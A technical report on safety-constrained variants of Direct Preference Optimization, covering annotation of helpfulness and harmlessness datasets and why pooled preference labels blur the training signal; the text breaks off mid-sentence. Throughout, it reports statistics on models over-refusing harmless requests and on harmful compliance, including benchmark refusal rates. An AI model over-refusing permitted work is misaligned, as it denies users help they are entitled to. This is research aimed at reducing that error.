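# Safety-Constrained and Multi-Objective Variants of Direct Preference Optimization

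## What problem do these training objectives address?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which an annotator has marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Training makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like a response, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO reaches the same goal in one stage of supervised training.

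Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, but the marks do not record the reason for the choice. An annotator may pick a response because it is more useful or because the alternative is dangerous, and the data look the same in both cases. In this report, "plain DPO" means DPO trained on a single ordering of this kind. C-DPO, SACPO, SafeDPO and MODPO replace that ordering with separate information on how helpful and how harmful each response is. They are intended to reduce both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

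### Two opposite errors

Over-refusal means fully or partly declining a harmless request. For example, a model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse to answer "How can I kill a Python process?" (*Reasoned Safety Alignment*, 2025), which only asks how to stop a program. Some papers call this error "exaggerated safety", following the test suite *XSTest* (2023).

Harmful compliance means giving a harmful answer to a harmful request. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports an example from its audit of 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). When a prompt asked which three words best describe the mentally ill and offered only lists of insults as options, a DeepSeek model chose one of the lists.

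It is hard to train a model to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones, because the two often share vocabulary and subject matter, and the easiest way to make a model refuse more harmful requests is to make it refuse more of everything. Steering experiments, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it generates text, show this effect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), refusals of both harmful and benign prompts rose as the vector grew stronger. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at intermediate strengths and closed as the strength rose further, so beyond some point stronger steering mostly added refusals of benign prompts.

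*OPIUM* (2026) reports steering results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. A standard refusal vector cut harmful compliance on 320 harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also lowered full answers on 318 benign prompts from 56.3% to 38.4%. A second vector, optimized for both goals, reduced harmful compliance only to 27.5% but raised full answers to 61.3%. The original model could therefore be improved on both measures at once. Steering is not preference training, so these results don't establish how DPO behaves.

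The pattern vanishes when one compares different models with each other. Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between the two error rates across their 21 models, which is effectively zero. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of benign prompts and complied harmfully with 0.3% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B had the opposite profile, at 0.3% and 29.7%. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, at 0.8% and 0.2%. Airavata-7B did badly on both: it refused 40.7% of benign prompts and still complied harmfully with 11.7% of toxic ones. (The very different Qwen figures in the steering experiments come from different prompts, a warning against comparing rates across benchmarks.)

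The trade-off between the two errors is therefore not fixed. Varying a single method's main setting produces a series of models, each with its own pair of error rates, and the best attainable pairs form a curve called the frontier. Moving along the frontier lowers one error rate and raises the other. A new training objective is worthwhile only if it shifts the frontier, and a lower rate of harmful compliance alone is not evidence that it does.

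### A toy example

Preference data can make a model either harmful or unhelpful. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most helpful response to a dangerous prompt is often the most unsafe one, so comparisons meant to teach helpfulness can reward harm. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model that refuses to answer counts as harmless but is of little help.

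An invented example with small numbers shows both tendencies. Suppose a user asks about household chemicals that react dangerously, and the model has only four possible replies. The reward r measures how helpful a reply is, and higher is better. The cost c measures how harmful it is, and any value above zero counts as unsafe. Before preference training, the model gives each reply with probability 0.25.

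| Reply | Reference probability | Reward r | Cost c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full harmful answer | 0.25 | 3 | +2 |
| B: helpful safe answer | 0.25 | 2 | −1 |
| C: refusal | 0.25 | 0 | −2 |
| D: poor harmful answer | 0.25 | 1 | +1 |

B is the most desirable reply, but A has a higher reward and C has a lower cost, so ranking by reward or cost alone would not put B first.

### From preferences to the DPO loss

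DPO needs a link between rewards, which nobody observes, and choices, which annotators do make. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, supplies it. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. It turns any gap in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. In the toy example A leads B by one point, so annotators who judge only helpfulness pick A about 73% of the time. They pick A over the refusal, a gap of three points, about 95% of the time.

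Preferences depend only on the difference between the rewards of two responses, so adding ten points to every reward leaves every preference unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't be used to tell whether a response is good or bad in absolute terms. This matters a lot for safety because the two responses in a pair may both be dangerous, and a threshold such as "cost above zero is unsafe" has to come from another kind of label.

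The next ingredient is a brake. A model that chases reward without limit tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers, and it drifts into territory where the reward estimates are no longer accurate. RLHF and DPO both hold it near a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before preference training. (Usually that means after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which it learns to imitate good example answers.) The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between the new model $\pi$ and the reference:

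$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The training goal is to maximize expected reward minus β times this divergence. β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model, and a larger β means staying closer. Written out for one prompt, the goal is to find the $\pi$ that maximizes

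$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big( r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big).$$

This problem has an exact solution. The trick is to write down a candidate and then check that nothing can beat it. The candidate takes each reference probability, multiplies it by an exponential in the reward, and rescales:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

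$Z(x)$ is simply the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Put this expression in place of $r$ in $J(\pi)$. The reference terms cancel, and what remains is

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best model.

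With β = 1, the four replies of the toy example get weights $e^3$, $e^2$, $e^0$ and $e^1$. After rescaling, the best model gives A with probability 0.64, B with 0.24, C with 0.03 and D with 0.09. Training on helpfulness alone has therefore raised the chance of a harmful answer from 50% to 73%. A smaller β lets training change the model more, so halving it to 0.5 raises the probability of A to 0.86, while doubling it to 2 lowers it to 0.46.

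The score $r$ does not have to measure helpfulness. With −c as the score, so that only avoiding harm counts, the formula gives A 0.01, B 0.26, C 0.70 and D 0.03. Harmful answers almost disappear, but the model now refuses 70% of the time, and the probability of the good reply, B, barely changes from the previous case. C is not strictly an over-refusal, since this prompt is risky, but a model that has learned to refuse whenever a safe and helpful answer was available seems likely to refuse harmless questions too.

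One obstacle remains before this becomes a practical training method. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is trivial for four replies and hopeless for a real language model. Here the Bradley–Terry model pays off, because it uses only differences in reward. Subtract the reward of a rejected response $y_l$ from that of a chosen response $y_w$, and the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel:

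$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

In the toy example, A's probability rose from 0.25 to 0.644, a log-ratio of 0.946, and B's fell from 0.25 to 0.237, a log-ratio of −0.054. The difference between the log-ratios is 1, which equals the gap between A's and B's rewards.

The last step is to put the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, where the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ stood, and to ask which parameters θ make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Maximizing that probability is the same as minimizing its negative logarithm, averaged over the dataset, and the result is the DPO loss:

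$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\Big( \beta\,\big[\, d_\theta(y_w) - d_\theta(y_l) \,\big] \Big), \qquad d_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $d_\theta(y)$ is the same log-ratio as in the toy check above. It is positive if training has made response $y$ more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely.

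Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaces the reward model with the language model's own probabilities, measured relative to those of a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a preference pair gets a large weight in an update when the model ranks its two responses in the wrong order, and that the weight shrinks as the model favors the chosen response more strongly. They also found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

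The DPO loss recovers the ideal model only if the preference data follow the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of A and B differ by about one point. If the data contain the pair only once, with A preferred, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so only the end of training limits the gap. Real preference datasets are often closer to the second case.

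### Bringing in safety

A constrained objective maximizes reward minus the KL penalty while keeping cost under a limit. The limit may apply to the expected cost over all prompts and responses (an average constraint) or to every response (a hard constraint). A weighted objective sets no limit and maximizes a weighted sum of several scores.

The constrained version has been around for longer than its DPO forms. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, fits one model for reward and another for safety and then balances them during reinforcement learning. Wachi and colleagues call that pipeline complex and unstable, and the appeal of DPO is that it might do the same job without reinforcement learning. The first half of the derivation carries over easily, because the closed-form solution accepts any score, including one that mixes reward and cost. The second half is harder. DPO needs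 pairs that annotators have ordered by that mixed score, and annotators usually judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Each of the four methods gets around this in its own way:

- MODPO, from *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, takes the weighted route and trains one model for each choice of weights, with a separate reward model supplying the second score.
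- C-DPO, from *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) by Liu, Zheng and Sun, builds new pairs from r − λc, where λ is a price per unit of cost, and adjusts λ to meet an average constraint.
- SACPO, the method of Wachi and colleagues, also aims at an average constraint but trains twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety, with the first model as the reference for the second.
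- SafeDPO, from *SafeDPO* (2026) by Kim, Kim and colleagues, aims at a hard constraint and uses yes/no safety labels to swap or discard pairs before a single round of training.

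## What do separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels record?

The experiments on C-DPO, SACPO, SafeDPO and MODPO rely on two related datasets from Peking University, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, so how these datasets were labeled limits what any of the four methods can learn.

### Two datasets from Peking University

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails* from more than 28,000 red-team prompts, which are questions written to lure a model into a harmful answer. The prompts came from two earlier collections, one of them Anthropic's, and the researchers kept only the question that opened each conversation. They then used Alpaca-7B, a small open model with weak safeguards, to generate several responses to each question, raising its sampling temperature (the randomness of its word choices) to 1.5 so that the responses would differ.

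A data-labeling firm tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' own answers at least 90% of the time. In the first of two stages, these annotators read a question together with its answer and checked the pair for 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and terrorism. They labeled an answer "safe" only if it raised no risk in any category. Because they judged the question and answer together, a sensible answer to a dangerous question counts as safe, while "I agree!" in reply to a bigoted remark counts as unsafe.

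In the second stage, an annotator saw one prompt with several responses, already labeled safe or unsafe, and ranked them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators ranked helpfulness without regard to law or morality, so if the user wanted a plan for a crime, the more detailed and workable plan ranked higher. The harmlessness ranking had to place every safe response above every unsafe one, so it adds information beyond the safety labels only when both responses in a pair are safe or both are unsafe.

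*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) kept the separate rankings but changed the source of the prompts. Language models, mostly Alpaca3-70B, wrote 77.6% of them. The researchers asked the models for harmful questions in each harm category, three at a time in order of rising severity. Three Alpaca models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote the responses. Twenty-eight people labeled the responses with help from AI, using 19 harm categories and three grades of severity. Minor harm needs no outside intervention, moderate harm needs a government or professional agency, and severe harm needs national or international resources.

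Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO on a smaller file, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, with about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. The SACPO models they compared it with were trained on the same file. BeaverTails-30k is a separate release, despite its similar name and size.

| Dataset | Prompts | Safety labels | Compared pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-30k | 7,774 | 30,207 | 30,144 |
| BeaverTails-330k | 16,851 | 333,963, on 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs | 361,903 |
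| PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | not listed | two per entry | about 30,000 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) | 44,600 | 265,000 | 166,800 |

Each entry in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K contains a prompt, two responses, labels for which response is more helpful and which is safer, and a yes/no safety label for each response. Kim and colleagues list no severity grade among these fields, so advice on leaving a restaurant without paying and a plan to manipulate a national market would get the same safety label.

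### What a single ordering loses

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a pair whose two rankings disagree. The paper codes the safety labels as +1 and −1, whereas here the safety indicator s is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "How to become a serial killer" |
| Response A | refuses and explains the legal risks |
| Response B | answers the request, more completely and with better structure |
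| More helpful | B |
| Safer | A |
| Safety indicator s | A: 0, B: 1 |

If an annotator instead gave one overall verdict and chose A, the dataset would record only "A chosen, B rejected". A pair of safe answers in which A was clearer would produce the same entry, and so would a pair of dangerous answers in which A was slightly less bad. With separate labels, there are 12 possible annotations of a pair, because there are two helpfulness orders, four combinations of safety labels, and two harmlessness orders when the safety labels match but only one when they differ. A single ordering reduces these to two.

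People also seem to find it harder to give one overall preference than to judge helpfulness and safety separately. When Dai and colleagues collected both kinds of labels on similar responses, annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on overall preference. The researchers inspected a tenth of the overall preference labels and approved fewer than 80% of them, compared with at least 90% of the separate labels.

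The yes/no labels also supply the safety threshold that comparisons alone cannot fix. Dai and colleagues fit a cost model c to both kinds of label at once. If $y_1$ is the more harmful response of a pair, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(c(x,y_1) - c(x,y_2)\big) + \log \sigma\big((2s_1 - 1)\,c(x,y_1)\big) + \log \sigma\big((2s_2 - 1)\,c(x,y_2)\big)\Big].$$

The left-hand term pushes the more harmful response to a higher cost. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, since $2s-1$ is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. Adding ten to every cost would leave the left-hand term unchanged, but the other two would penalize the higher costs of safe responses. The safety labels therefore place zero cost at the annotators' boundary between safe and unsafe.

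### Three kinds of pair

Two safety labels sort pairs into safe/safe, safe/unsafe and unsafe/unsafe. Safe/unsafe pairs then divide according to which response is more helpful. If the unsafe one is, the pair is a conflict pair, like the serial-killer example. The four replies from the household-chemicals example in the previous section (A, a full harmful answer; B, a helpful safe answer; C, a refusal; D, a poor harmful answer) give six pairs, which cover every case:

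| Pair | Kind | More helpful | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | safe/unsafe, conflict | A | B |
| A and C | safe/unsafe, conflict | A | C |
| C and D | safe/unsafe, conflict | D | C |
| B and D | safe/unsafe, no conflict | B | B |
| B and C | safe/safe | B | C |
| A and D | unsafe/unsafe | A | D |

The two rankings agree only on the pair B and D, so a single ordering of any other pair depends on which goal the annotator put first. The pair B and C matters most for over-refusal because it compares a useful safe answer with a refusal.

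Ji, Liu and colleagues report the share of safe responses but not the share of each pair type. Annotators labeled 42.68% of responses safe and 57.32% unsafe in BeaverTails-30k, and 44.64% safe and 55.36% unsafe in the larger version. If the two labels in a pair were independent, about 18% of pairs in the smaller version would be safe/safe, 49% safe/unsafe and 33% unsafe/unsafe. The true share of safe/unsafe pairs is probably lower, since Alpaca is likely to give a second unsafe answer to a question it has already answered unsafely.

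Conflict pairs are probably not rare. Ji, Liu and colleagues found no significant correlation between their reward model's helpfulness scores and the safety labels. If that holds within pairs, the unsafe response is more helpful than the safe one about half the time, which would make conflict pairs up to a quarter of the data. This is a rough estimate from totals, but it suggests that DPO on the helpfulness ordering alone would regularly train on pairs with the unsafe answer marked as chosen.

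### How HH-RLHF differs

Anthropic's older HH-RLHF dataset comes from the work that Bai, Jones and colleagues described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic instead separated the two goals by collecting helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in different tasks. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses in the helpfulness task, while in the harmlessness task they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and then picked the more harmless response.

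*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports 42,000 harmlessness and 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023) reports 161,000 training examples and 8,550 test examples for the whole release, so the 2024 paper's counts probably leave out some batches.

Each pair in HH-RLHF is ranked on either helpfulness or harmlessness, and we know which, unlike with a ranking that mixes the two. But no pair is ranked on both, so we can't identify the pairs where the more helpful response is the less harmless one. Individual responses also have no safety labels. The "more harmless" response may be the better of two safe answers or the less bad of two dangerous ones, and SafeDPO's rule for swapping and discarding pairs requires that information.

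Ji, Liu and colleagues compared the datasets by training Alpaca-7B on each and using GPT-4 to judge the result against the original model. Training on HH-RLHF with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, gave win rates of 64.93% on helpfulness and 66.21% on harmlessness, and the model often declined to answer or gave answers with little substance. PPO on a single combined ranking from the researchers' own annotators did about as well, at 65.07% and 68.64%. Safe RLHF with separate labels reached 85.57% and 82.57%. But Safe RLHF also adjusts its safety penalty during training, which the PPO runs did not, so the separate labels may explain only part of the gain.

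### What the labels leave out

Under the BeaverTails annotation guide, annotators should label a flat refusal safe but rank an answer with advice, facts or legal guidance as safer still. A curt refusal can therefore lose to another answer in the harmlessness ranking even though its yes/no label is always safe. In the chemicals example, the invented costs make refusal C safer than the helpful answer B, but an annotator following this guide might well reverse them. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later project on models that handle images as well as text, is stricter. It gives a bare refusal a harmlessness score of 0 and reserves scores of 2 and 3 for thorough, well-reasoned responses.

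The choice of prompts leaves a bigger gap. BeaverTails began with questions designed to cause trouble, and PKU-SafeRLHF began with models instructed to write harmful questions. Dai and colleagues included some prompts unrelated to safety, but their first round drew mainly on safety-related collections. Few pairs can therefore show a response that wrongly refuses a harmless request. In such a pair, both responses are safe and the helpfulness label favors the answer. No field records whether the prompt was harmless, so the data would look the same as for two ordinary answers of unequal quality.

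Safety labels also reflect one team's policy. The BeaverTails guide treats strong political opinions as unsafe. It also treats giving out a relative's contact details as unsafe, because the model cannot know who the user's relatives are. A model that learns these labels may refuse requests that many users would consider harmless. The guide counts false statements as unsafe only if they bear on ethics, law or personal safety, and it labels a badly wrong answer about the events of January 6 as safe. In Ji, Hong and colleagues' test, Meta's safety classifier, Llama-Guard, reached 78% accuracy, against 93% for a classifier they trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Part of that gap may come from different definitions of harm.

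Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, used PKU-SafeRLHF to train models from several open families and found that both DPO and SafeDPO raised over-refusal. The dataset's shortage of harmless prompts is a plausible cause but can't be the only one, because models trained on the same data with IPO, a relative of DPO with a different loss, resisted over-refusal, though they became only slightly safer.

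### How noisy the labels are

In BeaverTails-330k, where each question–answer pair received 3.34 annotations on average, annotators agreed on 81.68% of safety labels, 62.39% of helpfulness preferences and 60.91% of harmlessness preferences. The preference figures are not far above the 50% expected from coin-flipping, but they are consistent with the Bradley–Terry model if a typical pair of responses is about one reward point apart. The model gives a 73% chance of picking the better response in such a pair, so two annotators would agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%.

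BeaverTails-30k assigned each question–answer pair to only one annotator. At 73% reliability, more than a quarter of its comparisons would favor the worse response. DPO can average out such errors over many similar pairs, but it can also memorize them.

A similar calculation suggests that the safety labels are more dependable. If each annotator were right 90% of the time, two would agree in 82% of cases, close to the observed rate. About one label in ten would still be wrong, and in SafeDPO a wrong label can reverse the order of a pair or remove it. Dai and colleagues' cost model matched the safety labels 95.62% of the time in their first round of data collection but only 84.54% and 85.88% in the next two, after they had added new red-team prompts, perhaps because the newer responses were harder to judge.

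At first the BeaverTails annotators labeled safety and ranked responses in one pass, and the researchers rejected every batch from the first two weeks. Annotators and researchers disagreed about what counts as a harmless response to a harmful question, and about topics such as gun control. Splitting the task into two stages raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Over two months the annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. PKU-SafeRLHF also combined human and AI annotation to make labels more consistent, and Ji, Hong and colleagues report that this helped. Consistent labels can still be wrong, though, if the AI annotator keeps repeating the same mistake.

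For some of their MODPO experiments, Zhou and colleagues replaced the human preferences on 10,000 BeaverTails examples with labels from the reward and cost models that came with the dataset. They could then score the trained models with the same two models that had produced the labels. This tests the training method cleanly, but it doesn't fix the human labels. The reward model had matched human helpfulness choices on 78.13% of held-out pairs, and the cost model had matched harmlessness choices on 74.37%, so the new labels contain those models' errors.

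## What does plain DPO learn when one ordering mixes both goals?

Papers that propose a new safety objective usually compare it with "DPO", but they train that baseline on different sets of pairs. They use the same loss and differ in which response they treat as chosen. This matters most on conflict pairs, where the more helpful response is the unsafe one.

### Five training sets behind one name

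Kim and colleagues trained three DPO baselines on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. DPO-HELPFUL follows the helpfulness ordering and DPO-HARMLESS the harmlessness ordering. DPO-SAFEBETTER keeps the helpfulness ordering but drops every pair whose chosen response is unsafe.

Liu (2025), in *PEO*, trained similar baselines on BeaverTails-30k, including one called DPO-HH. The paper's description of the data suggests that DPO-HH used only pairs whose chosen response was both more helpful and more harmless, which would have excluded the pairs where the two goals conflict. However, its list of baselines suggests that DPO-HH pooled the helpfulness pairs with the harmlessness pairs, which would have included each conflicting pair twice, with opposite preference labels.

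A researcher can also keep only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe response and always mark the safe one as chosen.

| Training pairs | Names in papers | Response rewarded on a conflict pair |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ordering | DPO-HELPFUL, DPO-Help | the unsafe one |
| Harmlessness ordering | DPO-HARMLESS, DPO-Harm, Safe-DPO | the safe one |
| Safe-over-unsafe pairs only | no settled name | the safe one |
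| Helpfulness ordering, chosen response always safe | DPO-SAFEBETTER | neither, because the filter drops the pair |
| Both orderings pooled | possibly DPO-HH | each one, in half the labels |

In the household-chemicals example, the replies were a full harmful answer (A), a helpful safe answer (B), a refusal (C) and a poor harmful answer (D). With β = 1, the ideal model for the helpfulness ordering gives a harmful answer 73% of the time. The ideal model for the harmlessness ordering rarely gives a harmful answer, but it refuses 70% of the time.

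Safe-over-unsafe pairs compare each harmful answer with B and with C, but never B with C. This matters for over-refusal because none of the pairs train the model to prefer a useful safe answer to a refusal.

DPO-SAFEBETTER has a different gap, because its filter removes most comparisons that involve the most helpful harmful answers. If annotators always picked the more helpful response, only B over C and B over D would remain, and no pair would directly lower the probability of A. Annotators make mistakes, so a few pairs with A as the rejected response would survive. Kim and colleagues built this baseline to test whether filtering alone is enough, and it produced far more unsafe responses than SafeDPO did.

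### Why pooling blurs the signal

Suppose half the labels on A and B come from annotators who judge helpfulness and half from annotators who judge harmlessness, and the dataset doesn't record which is which. A leads B by one point of reward, so the helpfulness annotators pick A with probability σ(1), or 0.73. A's cost is three points higher, so the harmlessness annotators pick it with probability σ(−3), or 0.05. The pooled preference for A is

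$$p(A \succ B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-3) \approx 0.39, \qquad \log\frac{0.39}{0.61} \approx -0.45.$$

DPO would fit a score gap of −0.45 to this pair. Averaging the two score differences gives (1 − 3)/2 = −1, more than twice as large in magnitude.

The signal shrinks because each label records which response an annotator preferred but not by how much. If A's cost rose from 2 to 20, the average score difference would fall to −10, but the pooled preference would drop only from 0.39 to 0.37, because the harmlessness annotators already rejected A almost every time.

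Gaps that large do occur in reward-model scores. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user asking for a senator's home address. The reply with an address beat the refusal by 10.09 points on helpfulness and lost by 45.38 on harmlessness. If these scores behaved like Bradley–Terry rewards, pooled labels would split almost evenly between the two replies.

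The same thing happens in another of the paper's examples, which matters for over-refusal. A refusal that offered legitimate help scored 16.87 points higher than a bare refusal on helpfulness and only 6.19 points lower on harmlessness. Pooled labels would again split about evenly, so DPO would learn almost no preference for the more useful reply.

Pooled labels also don't fit any single set of scores. In the chemicals example, the pooled log-odds are −0.45 for A over B and 0.30 for B over C, so consistent scores would put A over C at −0.15. The pooled labels put it at −0.06. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved the general result that a mixture of Bradley–Terry populations is not itself a Bradley–Terry population. DPO has to settle for the best compromise. If all six pairs are equally common, that compromise gives these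 ideal probabilities at β = 1:

| Training signal | A: full harmful | B: helpful safe | C: refusal | D: poor harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ordering | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Harmlessness ordering | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Pooled labels | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Averaged scores | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

Pooling does better here than either ordering alone, since B becomes the most likely reply. But 36% of replies are still harmful, compared with 27% with averaged scores. Pooling shrinks the gap between A and C to about a fifth of its averaged size, but the gap between B and D only to about two thirds. A smaller β would widen every gap without restoring their relative sizes.

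### What decides the pooled ranking

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the unrecorded labeling criterion "hidden context". They proved that preference learning with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others. In the chemicals example, B wins 66% of its comparisons, C 52%, A 48% and D 34%. Averaged scores give the same order here, but they aren't guaranteed to.

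Shirali and colleagues showed that DPO follows the same rule, so its result depends on which responses the dataset contains. In one of their examples, two groups of annotators disagree about the best of three responses. Raising the share of the third response from 2% to 4% of the data reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data.

The result also depends on the mix of labels. In the chemicals example, most pooled labels favor A over the refusal C once helpfulness annotators supply 52% of them, and A over B once they supply about 66%. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports a corresponding effect in training two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. Opposite labels on the same pair partly canceled in the DPO loss, and the models learned the majority preference.

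Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling by combining the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. They trained reward models rather than chatbots, and checked how often each one scored a harmful reply to a jailbreak prompt (a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards) above a safe reply.

| Reward model's training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with human helpfulness choices |
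|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the helpfulness model's accuracy but still preferred the harmful reply a quarter of the time. The harmlessness model did no better than chance on helpfulness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) likewise found that models trained on mixed data did not consistently match those trained on one goal.

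Pooling preferences doesn't always rank harmful responses highest. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves, for sequences of actions in reinforcement learning, that pooled labels rank every safe sequence above every unsafe one if all annotators penalize unsafe behavior heavily enough. That condition might hold when annotators consider safety in a single overall judgment, but it can't hold for the BeaverTails helpfulness rankings, because those annotators ranked responses without regard to law or morality.

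No loss function can recover the average scores from pooled labels alone. If A wins 39% of comparisons, the labels could come from two groups that disagree sharply or from one group with a mild preference for B. Siththaranjan et al. and Shirali et al. each prove a version of this result. Recovering the averages requires some record of who made each comparison or which criterion they used.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

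DPO can also go wrong when the ordering is consistent. Its loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, so the loss falls whenever the rejected response's log-probability drops more than the chosen one's, even if both drop. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers that observed this displacement.

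Suppose a model responds to a dangerous prompt with a polite refusal 40% of the time, a curt refusal 40% of the time and a harmful answer 20% of the time. The only training pair prefers the polite refusal to the curt one. Training might end at 77%, 3% and 20%, which is what the annotator had in mind, or at 25%, 1% and 74%. These outcomes have nearly the same loss because the polite refusal is about 25 times as likely as the curt one in both, and the harmful answer doesn't appear in the loss.

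*Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains why the rejected response tends to dominate. The loss can keep falling as that response's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. If the combined probability of the two responses falls, the probability of responses outside the data must rise.

The responses that DPO makes more likely depend on how the network represents text. A language model stores a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a token becomes more likely when its vector lines up with the model's internal state. Razin and colleagues showed that, for one-token responses, DPO pushes that state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share.

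In an invented example, "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" has (1, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, −1). Preferring "No" to "Never" pushes the state towards (0, −1), which is perpendicular to the vector for "No" but points partly towards the one for "Yes".

Razin and colleagues saw this in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement and called for a one-token answer. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. Across all their runs, the preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. They call displacement benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as those with the opposite meaning. Some of the displacement was benign,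 such as when probability moved from "Yes" to "yes".

For longer responses, they derived a similarity score from the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes at each token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

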